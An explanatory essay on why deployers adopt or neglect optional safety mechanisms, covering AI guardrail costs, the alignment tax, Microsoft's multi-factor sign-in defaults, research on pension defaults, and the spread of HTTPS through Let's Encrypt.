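# Designing AI safety mechanisms that reluctant deployers will adopt

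## Why a safety mechanism can work and still go unused

A safety mechanism is any technical measure that makes harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Examples include a filter that blocks dangerous answers, a file format that cannot carry malicious code, and a step at which a person approves an action before the system takes it. The deployer is whoever puts a system into use and decides which protections run. This may be an AI company, a business building on that company's models, or a programmer working alone. Many safety mechanisms are optional for deployers, who often have no legal or contractual duty to install them.

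Suppose a small travel agency runs a booking chatbot on a model it downloaded for free. A research group publishes a free filter that stops nine in ten attempts to make such a chatbot write scam messages. The agency's one programmer tries it for an afternoon. Replies arrive half a second later, and the filter blocks a customer's question about carrying cash safely in Naples. The agency has never had a complaint about scam messages, which go to strangers, so the programmer turns the filter off.

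The filter's strength is fine. Strength is the share of harm that a mechanism prevents where it is running and properly configured, here 90 percent. Uptake is the share of deployers, or of use, in which the mechanism is running: if 200 out of 1,000 such agencies install the filter, uptake is 20 percent. Retention is the share of adopters who keep it on, without exceptions that empty it. If 120 of the 200 still run it intact a year later, retention is 60 percent and uptake has fallen to 12. Protection depends on strength and uptake together, so a filter that does very well in the laboratory can barely dent the number of scams. (It matters what one counts, too. If the 120 include the biggest booking sites, they may carry most of the conversations.)

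Retention is the hardest of these to observe, because a mechanism can stay installed after people have stopped heeding it. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with staff of security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. One interviewee predicted that an AI system would work fine for a while, so people would "skip the review, because it's easier", and keep skipping it until the system was making decisions they hadn't noticed handing over.

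Newer kinds of protection already show a gap between invention and use. AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, need an independent check that can stop an action before it happens. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that several research systems already provide one, and that the remaining gaps are in deployment and standardisation rather than in the mechanism's design.

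### What adoption costs the deployer

Deployment friction is everything that adoption costs the deployer. Money is only one part of it:

- Money: a commercial moderation service may charge for each message it checks, and human reviewers draw wages.
- Computing time: a second language model that screens the first has to process every message, so the computing bill grows with traffic.
- Delay: tests in *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) put one check at about 0.26 seconds with a moderation service, and 0.97 seconds with OpenAI's GPT-4o acting as the filter.
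- Setup work: a team that trains its own filter must first collect examples of what to block and what to let through.
- Broken features: one defence for agents withdraws permission to write once the agent has read untrusted content, so an assistant that has just read a web page must get fresh authorisation before it can save its notes.
- False positives, which are harmless requests or actions that a mechanism blocks: a filter on a medical chatbot refuses an ordinary question about drug doses.

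Reducing one of these burdens can increase another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of leading AI developers, compares several ways of detecting dangerous use. Prompting an existing language model to act as the filter takes little setup but costs the most to run. A dedicated classifier, a model trained only to sort text into permitted and forbidden, is cheaper and faster per message but takes longer to develop. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the main model's internal activity instead of its words. It adds almost no delay, but developers generally have to retrain it for each new version of the model. A deployer with plenty of engineers and heavy traffic will rank these options differently from the travel agency.

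Safety mechanisms can differ greatly in how much they slow a system down. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guardrails, meaning software around a model that checks its inputs, outputs or actions, on agents that control robots. On safe tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the underlying model, the slowest guardrail multiplied the time taken by about 20, the next by 15 and a third by nearly 5. With GPT-4o, the guardrails ranked in the same order, but those three caused much smaller slowdowns. The slowdown therefore depends on both the mechanism and the system it is added to, and a figure from one setting may be a poor guide to another.

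False alarm rates varied just as much in the same tests. Llama Guard, a filter model from Meta, wrongly flagged about 3 percent of harmless cases when it checked what the robot perceived and 18 percent when it checked the robot's written plan, plausibly because plans are full of action verbs that look risky out of context. Another guardrail, EMBGuard, wrongly flagged 27 percent of harmless plans when it saw only text. Adding the robot's camera image cut that to 18 percent and raised the share of tasks completed from 45 to 51 percent. But the image also diluted the signals of real danger and let more attacks through, so a deployer can sometimes reduce friction only by accepting weaker protection.

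### Why deployers hold back

A reluctant deployer is one who could adopt a protection but has little private reason to take on the burden. Deployers are reluctant for different reasons, which call for different remedies.

Some deployers lack the staff or the knowledge. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, nearly every interviewee named retrieval-augmented generation, which grounds a model's answers in documents it looks up, as a safeguard against invented answers, but only one reported using it. Many also favoured training a model further on their own data, but conceded that they had no suitable data, resources or expertise for it. A travel agency is worse placed than these security professionals. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a meeting of more than 45 specialists, reports an additional burden for builders who use open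 models, whose files anyone can download. Safety tools for these models duplicate one another and often do not work together, which adds development time and therefore cost. Most closed models, which customers reach only through the developer's online service, come with some filters already in place.

In other cases the deployer is perfectly able to act, but the harm falls on someone else. Economists call this an externality: a cost or benefit that one party's activity brings to an uninvolved third party. Car exhaust is the textbook case, and the travel agency's scam messages are another. A little notation makes the problem exact. Let *b* be what a mechanism is worth to the deployer, *c* the friction, and *e* the harm it spares everyone else. The deployer comes out ahead by adopting only if *b* > *c*. Society as a whole comes out ahead if *b* + *e* > *c*. The troublesome region is the one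 between:

*b* < *c* < *b* + *e*

Suppose the filter saves the agency €100 a year in awkward correspondence, costs it €800 in programmer's time and lost bookings, and saves strangers €5,000. The agency should install it for everyone's sake, but it has no financial reason to.

Most of the security staff, by contrast, wanted AI tools to err towards false positives, because an analyst can discard a false alarm while a missed attack may let an intruder stay in the network. They live with the consequences of a miss, so their *b* is large, and they find it worthwhile to accept friction that would deter the travel agency. Reputation can have some of the same effect by making a company suffer for harm it allowed to outsiders. François and colleagues say reputational risk is often a key motive for safety measures where regulation is missing or unsettled. That motive is presumably weaker for little-known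 firms.

Other measures go unused because they break something customers pay for. Even a deployer that has capable staff and suffers some of the harm may lose more from a worse product than from an occasional incident. Competition makes this problem worse. The security teams described intense economic pressure to bring AI into their work, and many were willing to do so despite doubts about its reliability.

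### The alignment tax

AI safety researchers use the term *alignment tax* for the extra resources, such as developers' time or computing, that a safe AI system needs compared with an unsafe one, or for the performance it loses. Wiktionary traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described it as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", where alignment means that the system robustly tries to do what its operator wants. At one extreme, the tax is zero and nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version. At the other, making the system safe removes all of its usefulness, so deployers must choose between an unsafe system and none. Most real cases presumably lie between these extremes.

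The word "tax" can mislead, because economists usually propose taxing the party that causes an externality (a Pigouvian tax), while the alignment tax falls on the party that prevents harm, and no government collects it. The alignment tax also differs from deployment friction in who bears it. A model developer may spend heavily on training a model to refuse dangerous requests, then sell it to a travel agency that has nothing to install and notices no difference. The developer has borne a real alignment tax, but the agency faces almost no friction.

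Christiano distinguishes two responses to the alignment tax. One is to get developers to pay it, either by persuading them individually or by arranging agreements under which they all pay, so that none loses ground to a rival. A summary posted under Christiano's *ai alignment landscape* classifies part of strategy and policy work as improving the ability to pay. The other response is to reduce the tax through research, either by advancing kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. In a 2022 paper on training models with human feedback, Ouyang and colleagues write that the tax should be low because a high one encourages people to use more capable, unaligned models.

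Christiano was discussing how to build advanced AI, but both responses also apply to something as small as a chatbot filter. Fines, reputation and customers' demands raise *b*, and better engineering lowers *c*. François and colleagues also pair the two, naming lower barriers to implementation as another powerful lever alongside regulation. But engineering alone has a limit. If a deployer gains nothing from a protection, *b* is zero and even a tiny *c* is reason enough to leave it off. In that case, adoption requires either almost no friction or somebody else making the choice.

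### Defaults and the supply chain

An opt-in safety filter stays off until a deployer turns it on. Making it opt-out doesn't change how well the filter works, but it means that only deployers who don't want it have to act. The filter still adds delay and produces false positives, so even if the new default raises uptake on the first day, deployers may turn it off over the following months.

Somebody has to set the default, and that is frequently not the deployer who lives with it. One AI product commonly combines the work of at least four participants, as *AI Supply Chains* (2025) illustrates. The main points at which someone can act are these:

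| Who | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to refuse, filter traffic on its own service, set defaults for customers | Cannot foresee every use; loses control once people download the model |
| Hosting platform | Scan the files it distributes, warn users, refuse uploads | Knows little about the final product |
| Maintainers of a software library | Choose which format or loading method applies when a programmer specifies nothing | Older programs may depend on the previous behaviour |
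| Application builder | Add filters and approval steps, set their sensitivity, grant exceptions | May not know the model's weaknesses; often has few staff |
| End user | Approve or refuse an action, switch off prompts where the product allows it | Sees almost nothing of the earlier stages |

Knowledge and control rarely sit in the same place along this chain. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, observe that developers know their models' failings but not how customers will use them. The firms that adapt a model are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they customise it for the settings where harm actually occurs. Commercial confidentiality can also keep warnings from travelling down the chain. At the far end stands the recipient, who experiences the system's action without having had any part in producing it, and who in the travel agency's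 case receives the scam. (Terms vary. Reed and colleagues reserve "deployer" for the firms between developer and user, while the EU's AI Act applies it to the party they call the user.)

It can also be unclear who is responsible for what an agent did. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, which found that only 28 percent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible human across all their systems.

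In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the median respondent held developers of general-purpose models "highly" or "primarily" responsible for nearly all of 24 risks. One expert cited, among other reasons, the developers' control over default settings. The experts also judged that people harmed by AI lack the leverage to reduce the risk themselves. The case for acting early in the supply chain is stronger because a few companies are concentrated at the top. *AI Supply Chains* warns that these companies can take unilateral steps that affect everyone below them, and that a flaw in one model update can spread to countless products. A protective default should spread the same way, as long as downstream developers don't change it.

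### Telling friction from indifference and ignorance

Deployers may leave a mechanism unused because they don't care or have never heard of it, so low uptake alone does not show that it was too much trouble. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) asked 38 people in software work why they used no generative AI tools. About 23 percent lacked the skills or the time, 21 percent saw no need and 10 percent were unaware of the tools or their uses. With so few respondents, the gap between the top two answers is about one person. These tools promise to help the person who installs them, and indifference probably matters more when the benefit goes to strangers.

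A rise in uptake after a mechanism is turned on by default is also ambiguous, since deployers who are indifferent or unaware will keep whatever is already on. It would be better evidence that friction had held uptake down if more deployers who already knew of the mechanism chose to adopt it after it became cheaper or easier to use, while its strength, its publicity and the rules stayed the same. The evidence would be stronger still if uptake did not rise among similar deployers who never got the easier version, and if those who had switched the mechanism off blamed a specific problem and switched it back on once that problem was fixed.

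## Multi-factor sign-in: from an option to a default

Multi-factor authentication requires anyone signing in to give a second proof of identity in addition to the password, such as a code from a phone app. A thief who has stolen only the password can't get in.

To get organisations to use multi-factor sign-in, Microsoft offered it as an option from 2014, turned it on by default for new customers from 2019, and has required it for some kinds of sign-in since 2024. The deployers here are the organisations that rent Microsoft's email, document and cloud services, whose administrators decide how staff sign in. They have more reason than most reluctant deployers to want the protection, because a break-in harms them first.

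### Six years as an option

Microsoft began with its consumer accounts, used for services like Xbox and Hotmail. These accounts had no administrator, so Microsoft could require users to register a second factor. Weinert (2020) recalls in *Introducing security defaults* that some users objected, but that between 2014 and 2019 account retention rose by more than 10 percent and the rate of compromise fell to about a sixth of what it had been. Weinert was Microsoft's director of identity security, so this is the vendor's own account, and other things changed in those five years. Still, the extra step doesn't seem to have driven many people away.

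Organisations got the same tools in 2014 but had to switch them on, and most didn't. In January 2020 Weinert wrote that, on the most optimistic measure, about 9 percent of organisational users ever met a multi-factor check, despite "marketing, tweeting, and shouting from the rooftops". Two months later The Register's *Enable that MF-ing MFA*, a news report on a talk by Weinert and a colleague, gave a figure of 11 percent. It also reported that, with so few users protected, attackers were taking over about 0.5 percent of organisational accounts every month, or about 50 a month at a company with 10,000 staff.

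Weinert's explanation is mostly that customers weren't paying attention to security. A small business or a lone developer wants to get email working as quickly as possible, and won't look at security settings until somebody has broken in. Many customers had no IT staff.

Multi-factor sign-in also caused friction. Older email programs and office tools can send only a username and a password, and an attacker who finds such a route open can bypass the second factor. Proper protection therefore means closing the old routes, which breaks whatever still depends on them. In September 2018, Microsoft began turning off old-style sign-in for its own employees. A small trial went well, so the team moved on to the sales force, about 60,000 people, and the phone calls started in the middle of the night. The change had broken a telesales application for everyone because it relied on a single account that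 signed in the old way. Microsoft reversed the change. The team then kept 90 days of sign-in records to find out which tools still used the old method, including those for building Windows and Office, tracked down the owners and worked through the list. By March 2019, it had turned off the old method for 94 percent of users.

Few customers could have copied this, because administrators needed Conditional Access to make exceptions or to test a rule by logging the sign-ins it would have blocked. That feature came only with a premium licence.

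### Turning it on for new customers

In October 2019 Microsoft introduced "security defaults", a free set of sign-in protections with a single on-off switch. It makes every user register a second factor, requires that factor mainly when someone signs in on a new device or application (more often for administrators), and blocks the old sign-in methods. Microsoft began switching it on for new customers, while existing customers could turn it on themselves.

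By 9 January 2020, about eleven weeks later, the bundle was running for more than 60,000 new organisations, and more than 5,000 existing ones had opted in. A few hundred, roughly 1 percent, had opted out. Most of those left to use Conditional Access, which can also require a second factor, so not all of them should count as failures of retention, and some probably ended up better protected.

The figures suggest that hardly anyone minded the bundle enough to switch it off early on, when there was little for it to disrupt. Comparing the 60,000 with the 5,000 doesn't show how much the default raised adoption, because Weinert doesn't say how many existing customers could have opted in, so there is no opt-in rate to compare with. New customers also differ from existing ones, since an organisation that signed up last week has no telesales application to break. Eleven weeks is also a short time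 for customers to become annoyed enough to switch the bundle off.

Better evidence of inattention came in May 2022, when *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (Weinert, 2022) announced that Microsoft would extend the bundle to existing customers who had never changed their security settings. Those customers held about 60 million accounts, and they could have turned the bundle on for free at any time in the previous two and a half years. In the notation of the previous section, Microsoft had already cut much of *c*, but these organisations still had not turned it on.

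Microsoft began the extension with customers who weren't using Conditional Access, had never tried security defaults and had no active software that relied on the old sign-in. Their administrators got an email and then, from late June, a prompt to accept at once, postpone for up to 14 days or opt out. Once security defaults were on, each user had another 14 days to register. Microsoft left customers on older software until later. This order is practical because it starts where friction is lowest, but a low opt-out rate in the first groups would therefore be a poor guide to the rate in the last ones.

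### What the 80 percent figure measures

By the 2022 announcement, more than 30 million organisations were running security defaults. Weinert writes that these organisations experience 80 percent less compromise than customers overall, and that most leave the defaults on.

The 80 percent figure compares two different groups of organisations, so it doesn't show how the same organisations would fare with and without the bundle. One group is largely customers who joined after October 2019, and the other is all customers, including long-established companies with old software and more to steal. Size alone could produce a gap. At 0.5 percent a month, an organisation with 10,000 accounts loses 50 a month, while one with ten accounts loses one every 20 months. If Microsoft counted incidents per organisation (Weinert doesn't say), a group full of very small new organisations would look far safer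 even with no protection.

Other differences tend to lower the estimate. Weinert describes organisations without security staff, which the bundle is for, as often the most vulnerable. The comparison population also includes the 30 million protected organisations, which makes the gap look smaller than it would against unprotected customers only. So the true effect could be higher than 80 percent or well below it. Even an unbiased estimate would cover the whole bundle, including the block on old sign-in methods, not just the second factor.

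During the 2022 extension, Microsoft could have randomly chosen which eligible customers got the prompt in June and which got it in December. Comparing all the customers in each group over the months in between, including those who opted out, would have isolated the effect of changing the default.

Weinert also reports that, by Microsoft's figures, more than 99.9 percent of hacked accounts have no multi-factor sign-in. Most accounts of any kind had none, so this figure alone doesn't show how well it protects accounts. With uptake at 11 percent, 89 percent of hacked accounts would lack a second factor even if it were useless. But if accounts with the protection are 11 percent of all accounts and only 0.1 percent of the hacked ones, their risk is about 99.2 percent lower than that of the rest.

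Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, arrived at almost the same number by a more careful route. All of them worked at Microsoft. Their difficulty was that customers often don't report break-ins and nobody can check billions of accounts by hand. They borrowed a method that epidemiologists use to count things people under-report, such as drug use. Specialists reviewed a sample of business accounts that had shown suspicious activity between 22 April and 22 September 2022, and counted the confirmed break-ins. The researchers then used a random sample of all accounts to estimate what fraction of the total such reviews catch, and scaled up:

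estimated total = confirmed cases ÷ fraction caught

If reviews catch 2 percent of all cases and reviewers confirm 1,000, the total is about 50,000. The researchers made this estimate separately for accounts with and without the second factor, applying a small correction for bias.

| | With multi-factor sign-in | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins that reviewers confirmed | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Estimated break-ins among all accounts | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
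| Estimated share of accounts compromised | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

The reduction in risk is 1 − 0.0079/1.0071, or 99.22 percent. This result is observational, since no one assigned the second factor at random. An administrator who turns it on may also train staff and close unused accounts, which would account for some of the reduction.

A second analysis in the same study avoids part of the problem. Among 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords, the researchers found 7,861 with multi-factor sign-in where attackers had definitely tried the stolen password. The second factor stopped 98.6 percent of the attacks. Better passwords can't explain that, because the attackers already had the passwords. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66 percent of cases and Microsoft's phone app in just under 1 percent. More determined attackers probably do better. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study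 of consumer accounts in which such checks stopped every automated attack and 96 percent of mass phishing attempts, but only 76 percent of attacks aimed at a particular person.

In 2020 organisations had access to multi-factor sign-in, which stopped 99 percent of break-ins where it was used, but only 9 percent of users had it. Assuming those users faced typical risks, it prevented about 9 percent of the break-ins that would otherwise have happened. A measure that stopped only a quarter of break-ins but covered every user would have prevented more.

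Meyer and colleagues report that adoption of multi-factor sign-in grew by more than 400 percent between 2019 and 2022. Dividing their estimated break-ins by their estimated break-in rates implies about 750 million accounts with multi-factor sign-in and 700 million without, so slightly more than half were protected. It is hard to say how much of the rise the new default caused, because some organisations would have adopted it anyway.

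### From default to requirement

Microsoft has stopped relying on defaults for its most sensitive sign-ins. In October 2024 it began requiring a second factor at the web portals administrators use to run its cloud services, and in February 2025 it began extending the rule to the portal for its Microsoft 365 office products. Microsoft says customers cannot opt out, and it makes no exception for test environments or for the emergency accounts that organisations keep in case everyone else is locked out. Customers with complex systems could postpone this first phase until 30 September 2025. Microsoft reported that by March 2025 it had rolled out the rule for the main portal to all customers of Azure, its cloud platform.

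The second phase covers the command-line tools and programming interfaces that engineers use to create, change or delete cloud resources. This phase is harder because many organisations have scripts that sign in to user accounts with a stored password, with nobody present to enter a code from a phone. Those scripts have to move to accounts meant for software, which are exempt from the rule. Microsoft moved the start from September to 1 October 2025 and planned to apply the rule gradually. Customers could request a delay until 1 July 2026 at the latest. That date has passed, so under the published timetable no postponements should still be in effect.

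The requirement applies to people who administer cloud services, not to those who only read email or use a company application. For those users, Microsoft still turns security defaults on for new customers and lets an administrator turn them off. Since July 2024, however, the defaults no longer give users 14 days to register. Requirements imposed in stages can also take a long time to reach everyone. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, has been requiring multi-factor sign-in for one group after another, and in 2025 Microsoft reported that almost half of contributing users had enabled it.

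### What research on defaults adds

Microsoft's record doesn't isolate the effect of the default from everything else that changed, so the causal evidence has to come from elsewhere, and much of the best of it concerns pensions. Many US employers offer a 401(k), a retirement account into which employees pay part of their wages, often with a contribution from the employer.

Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health care and insurance company that began enrolling new employees in its 401(k) automatically on 1 April 1998, unless they declined. New employees had previously had to sign up. The researchers compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after, when each group had worked there for 3 to 15 months. Participation was 37 percent in the earlier group and 86 percent in the later one. Employees were not randomly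 assigned in this natural experiment, but the two groups were similar, and the company did not change the employer's contribution or the investment options. It also dropped a one-year waiting period. Madrian and Shea checked whether that mattered by comparing two groups that both had to sign up, only one of which had faced the full wait, and found participation of 49 percent in each.

The extra participation raised savings less than it might seem, because the company had set the default contribution at 3 percent of pay and 76 percent of the automatically enrolled participants stayed there. Earlier participants had most often chosen 6 percent. The average contribution among participants fell from 7.4 percent of pay to 4.4, so the average over all new employees, including nonparticipants, rose only from about 2.7 percent to 3.8. Some of those at 3 percent would otherwise have saved nothing,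 but Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12 percent of new employees would have joined anyway at a different rate and were at 3 percent because of the default. A weak default can lead people to accept less than they would have chosen themselves.

Defaults seem to work partly because people read them as advice. The company put automatic enrollees' money into a low-risk money market fund. Longer-serving employees who joined the plan after the change also became much more likely to choose that fund, although the company never enrolled them automatically. They had to choose a fund themselves, so laziness can't explain the shift.

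A jump of 49 points is larger than average for a switch from opt-in to opt-out. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that each compared opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice. On average, uptake was 0.68 standard deviations higher under opt-out (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, the average difference was about 27 percentage points.

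The results varied very widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten were indistinguishable from zero and two were clearly negative, and sampling error accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and apparently worse for environmental choices. They also worked better where the design implied a recommendation or made the preselected option seem like the status quo. Surprisingly, the ease of staying with the default made no detectable difference. Jachimowicz and colleagues are cautious about this finding because they relied on raters' judgements of each design and few of the studies deliberately varied the effort of opting out.

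In that analysis, the size of the default effect did not differ significantly between choices the researchers coded as mainly benefiting the chooser and those coded as mainly benefiting other people. This is mildly encouraging for getting reluctant deployers to adopt protections whose benefits go to strangers, but because the 58 results were very mixed, the failure to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none.

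*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers 126 randomised trials, involving 23 million people, by two teams that apply behavioural science to American government services. The average intervention raised uptake by 1.4 percentage points, from a base of about 17 percent. In 26 trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos estimate in the published version that selective publication of striking results, made worse by small samples, accounts for about 70 percent of that gap. The main analysis leaves out the only trial that changed a default, so it doesn't show that defaults disappoint in practice, as people sometimes claim. The trials mostly tested reminders, simpler letters and comparisons with other people's behaviour, which makes them comparable to Microsoft's years of marketing before 2019. A research group that publishes a safety tool and then promotes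 it energetically is doing much the same thing, and should probably expect gains of a few points at most.

The more serious challenge to defaults is that their effects may shrink over time. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) re-examines pensions using longer records. It covers nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, between 2005 and 2011, and compares 62,430 people hired in the year after each change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year, as early research did, suggests that these policies raise saving by an average of 2.6 percent of income. Following people for up to five years and accounting for what happened when they left lowers the estimated long-run effect by 77 percent, to 0.6 percent of income.

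Several things eat away at the gain. Employees who had to opt in gradually caught up. Many people changed jobs before they had a right to keep their employer's contributions, and departing employees took 42 percent of the money out as cash. People also refused the yearly increases far more often than expected. An earlier study had put acceptance at about 85 percent, but it mostly observed whether people had opted out before the first increase, not whether the increase went ahead. In a wider sample of 21 plans, Choi and colleagues found that only 43 percent of employees actually moved up on the first date, 36 percent on the second and 29 percent on the third. (Records from Vanguard, a large pension provider, show higher acceptance, at around 60 percent.)

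Microsoft's count of a few hundred opt-outs has the same weakness as the 85 percent figure. It comes from the first weeks, before most organisations had replaced a system, acquired another company or hired an administrator with different views.

### From savers to organisations

Nearly all of this research is about individuals, often deciding about their own money, whereas a company that runs AI systems has engineers, a budget and meetings. Some of the findings should still apply to companies, most likely those on inertia. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2022), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 trials that American city departments had run to improve their own letters and messages. The departments later used the tested version in 27 percent of cases, even though they had staff and, in many cases, had helped to produce the evidence. The 60 million accounts in organisations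 that had never touched a security setting suggest the same on a larger scale.

The advice effect should carry over too, perhaps strongly, since a small firm has good reason to think Microsoft knows more about account security than it does. But if a model developer ships a mild filter as the default, some deployers may take mild to be the recommended level, much as employees took 3 percent to be a sensible savings rate. Defaults should also matter most for deployers with the fewest resources. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, participation without automatic enrolment ranged from 13 percent in the lowest-paid group to 68 percent in the highest. With automatic enrolment, it ranged from 80 to 95 percent.

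Defaults may have less effect on companies than on individuals. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) found that the advantage of a default was trivial or absent when people had longer to decide, and a company with a security team can take as long as it likes. It can also measure the disruption a protection causes. A saver hardly notices 3 percent of pay going into a pension, but a company notices a broken sales system the same day. Microsoft's own engineers believed in one protection but reversed it within one phase of its introduction. They had the skill to find the cause and restore the protection, which many customers lack. They also had a strong motive, because their own accounts were at risk.

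That motive makes sign-in security a favourable case. Savers get the pension, and organisations that adopt multi-factor sign-in keep intruders out of their own files, so leaving the default alone usually benefits the deployer as well as everyone else. Where *b* is close to zero, deployers lack that motive, and one engineer's decision can remove a protection from thousands of users. Later cases include protective defaults that engineers disabled and others that vendors themselves weakened.

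Microsoft also had more control than most people who release AI safety tools. Because it runs the service, it could see which customers still used old software, leave them until last, send warnings, grant postponements and eventually block access. Researchers who publish a filter for a downloadable model can choose its default settings, but after release they can't see who has switched it off or what broke.

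## Web encryption: an easy protection spread and a stronger one was withdrawn

Millions of people and organisations run websites, and each decides which protections to install. No company runs the web the way Microsoft runs its cloud services. Browser makers such as Google (Chrome) and Mozilla (Firefox) can only influence website operators from outside.

Over roughly the past decade, these operators have had three protections against people who tamper with the connection between a site and its visitors. HTTPS encryption became nearly universal. Few sites adopted public key pinning, which was stronger against one serious attack, and browser makers removed it. Certificate Transparency detects that attack only after it happens, but it now covers practically every public site, and most operators have never had to think about it.

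### What a certificate is and what it used to cost

When a browser fetches a page over plain HTTP, the web's original protocol, anyone who controls part of the route can read or change the page. That might be the owner of a café's Wi-Fi or an internet provider that inserts its own advertisements. HTTPS is the encrypted version. A visitor could still have a private connection to an impostor, so the site must also present a certificate, a small file that ties its domain name to a cryptographic key and is digitally signed by a *certificate authority* that has checked the tie. Every browser has a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts.

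An online shop has good reason to want web encryption, but the owner of a recipe site has much less, because snooping and inserted code mostly harm the site's readers.

*Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) reported that authorities charged between $20 and almost $1,000 for a certificate. Fewer than 300,000 certificates existed, while 40 million names were registered under .com alone. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, so it spread among merchants and banks but little further.

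Nine years later certificates were still expensive. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 2015 the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering a single domain, and $766 for one that also covered its subdomains. One seller charged $597 extra for a more modern, safer type of key.

Besides paying for a certificate, the operator had to choose a seller, generate a key with obscure commands, prove control of the domain, wait (sometimes for days) and then work out how to configure the server. In usability studies, installation alone often took administrators over an hour. Operators had to repeat the whole process every year or so, and about a fifth of certificates lapsed before anyone renewed them. A 2013 study that Aas and colleagues cite found that only 45 percent of certificates were correctly configured, while about 13 percent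 were configured so badly that some visitors couldn't reach the site. Encryption no longer slowed servers noticeably, so nearly all the difficulty was in getting and installing the certificate.

### Making the certificate free and automatic

Let's Encrypt is a nonprofit certificate authority that opened to the public on 3 December 2015. Its certificates are free, and the process is automated on both sides. A program on the website's server requests a certificate for a domain such as example.org. Let's Encrypt sends back a challenge, which the program usually answers by placing a particular file at a specified address on the site. Let's Encrypt fetches the file to confirm that the requester controls the domain, then issues the certificate. The program installs the certificate and later renews it in the same way.

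The certificates last only 90 days, while most authorities sold ones that lasted a year or more. Aas and colleagues, most of whom helped found the service, chose the shorter life partly to push operators to automate renewal, since few people want to renew by hand four times a year. Once a program renews the certificate, the protection stays on without the operator having to remember anything.

Let's Encrypt gave up some scrutiny of applicants by checking only that they control the domain. Some certificate authorities also sell certificates for which they inspect company documents. This more expensive check added little protection in practice, because research had found that visitors didn't notice or understand the difference, and browsers treated all valid certificates alike. Neither kind of certificate shows that a site's operator is honest, and Aas and colleagues list phishing among the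 problems they have not solved.

By January 2019 the service had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names, and it had more valid certificates in circulation than all other authorities combined. In May 2019 it had 13 full-time staff.

### How much of the rise was due to cheap certificates

In 2015, between 30 and 45 percent of page loads in Chrome used HTTPS. The range was 72 to 95 percent by 2019 and roughly 95 to 99 percent by about 2020. Google's search engine had given encrypted sites a slight advantage since August 2014. Chrome began labelling some unencrypted pages "Not secure" in January 2017 and all of them in July 2018. During the same years, hosting companies turned on HTTPS for the websites they ran for customers.

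The dates only partly show what caused the growth in encryption. eWeek reported figures from Josh Aas, who heads the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, showing that the encrypted share of page loads rose from about 39.5 percent in December 2015 to 46 percent in August 2016. Chrome's labels came later, so they can hardly explain that gain, although Let's Encrypt wasn't responsible for all of it either. The effect of the search advantage is harder to separate because the advantage began more than a year before Let's Encrypt opened and continued throughout. Google at first described it as a very light signal.

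Page loads may also be the wrong measure of what cheap certificates did. More than a third of the million most popular sites used Let's Encrypt in 2019, yet it ranked only fourth among certificate authorities by connections from a test version of Firefox. Page loads are concentrated on big sites, whose owners could always afford $178 and an afternoon of an engineer's time. Cheap certificates probably explain much of the spread of encryption among small sites and a smaller part of the rise in encrypted traffic.

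Free, automatic certificates made it practical for hosting companies to switch all their sites to HTTPS at once, so the hosts' role is not really a rival explanation. At the 2015 average price of a certificate, a company that hosted a million sites would have owed $178 million a year to encrypt them all, though it would surely have negotiated a lower price, and somebody would have had to install each certificate. In 2016, WordPress.com switched over all its customers who used their own domain names. They got HTTPS without choosing it, much as Microsoft's new customers got multi-factor sign-in.

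Free certificates alone do not seem to have been enough. Another authority, StartCom, had offered them for non-commercial sites since 2011, and most page loads were still unencrypted four years later. StartCom's certificates required manual work, and it charged to cancel them, which hurt sites when a serious bug called Heartbleed forced many to cancel theirs. Sophos, a security company, also attributes the spread of Let's Encrypt to automation as well as price. StartCom and Let's Encrypt differed in several ways, so this single comparison supports the view that automation mattered but doesn't show how much.

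### Pinning: a strong protection that could lock out customers

HTTPS has a weakness that no site operator can fix alone. Any certificate authority that a browser trusts can sign a certificate for any website. An attacker who breaks into the most careless authority can therefore impersonate a bank that has never done business with that authority. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, produced false certificates for Google's sites, among others.

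Chrome already had a built-in defence for Google's own sites, a fixed list of the keys that those sites could use. According to *HTTP Public Key Pinning* (2017), an article by the certificate seller Entrust, these built-in "pins" helped expose the DigiNotar attack and, in 2012, a certificate that the authority TURKTRUST had issued by mistake. But Google couldn't add every website by hand.

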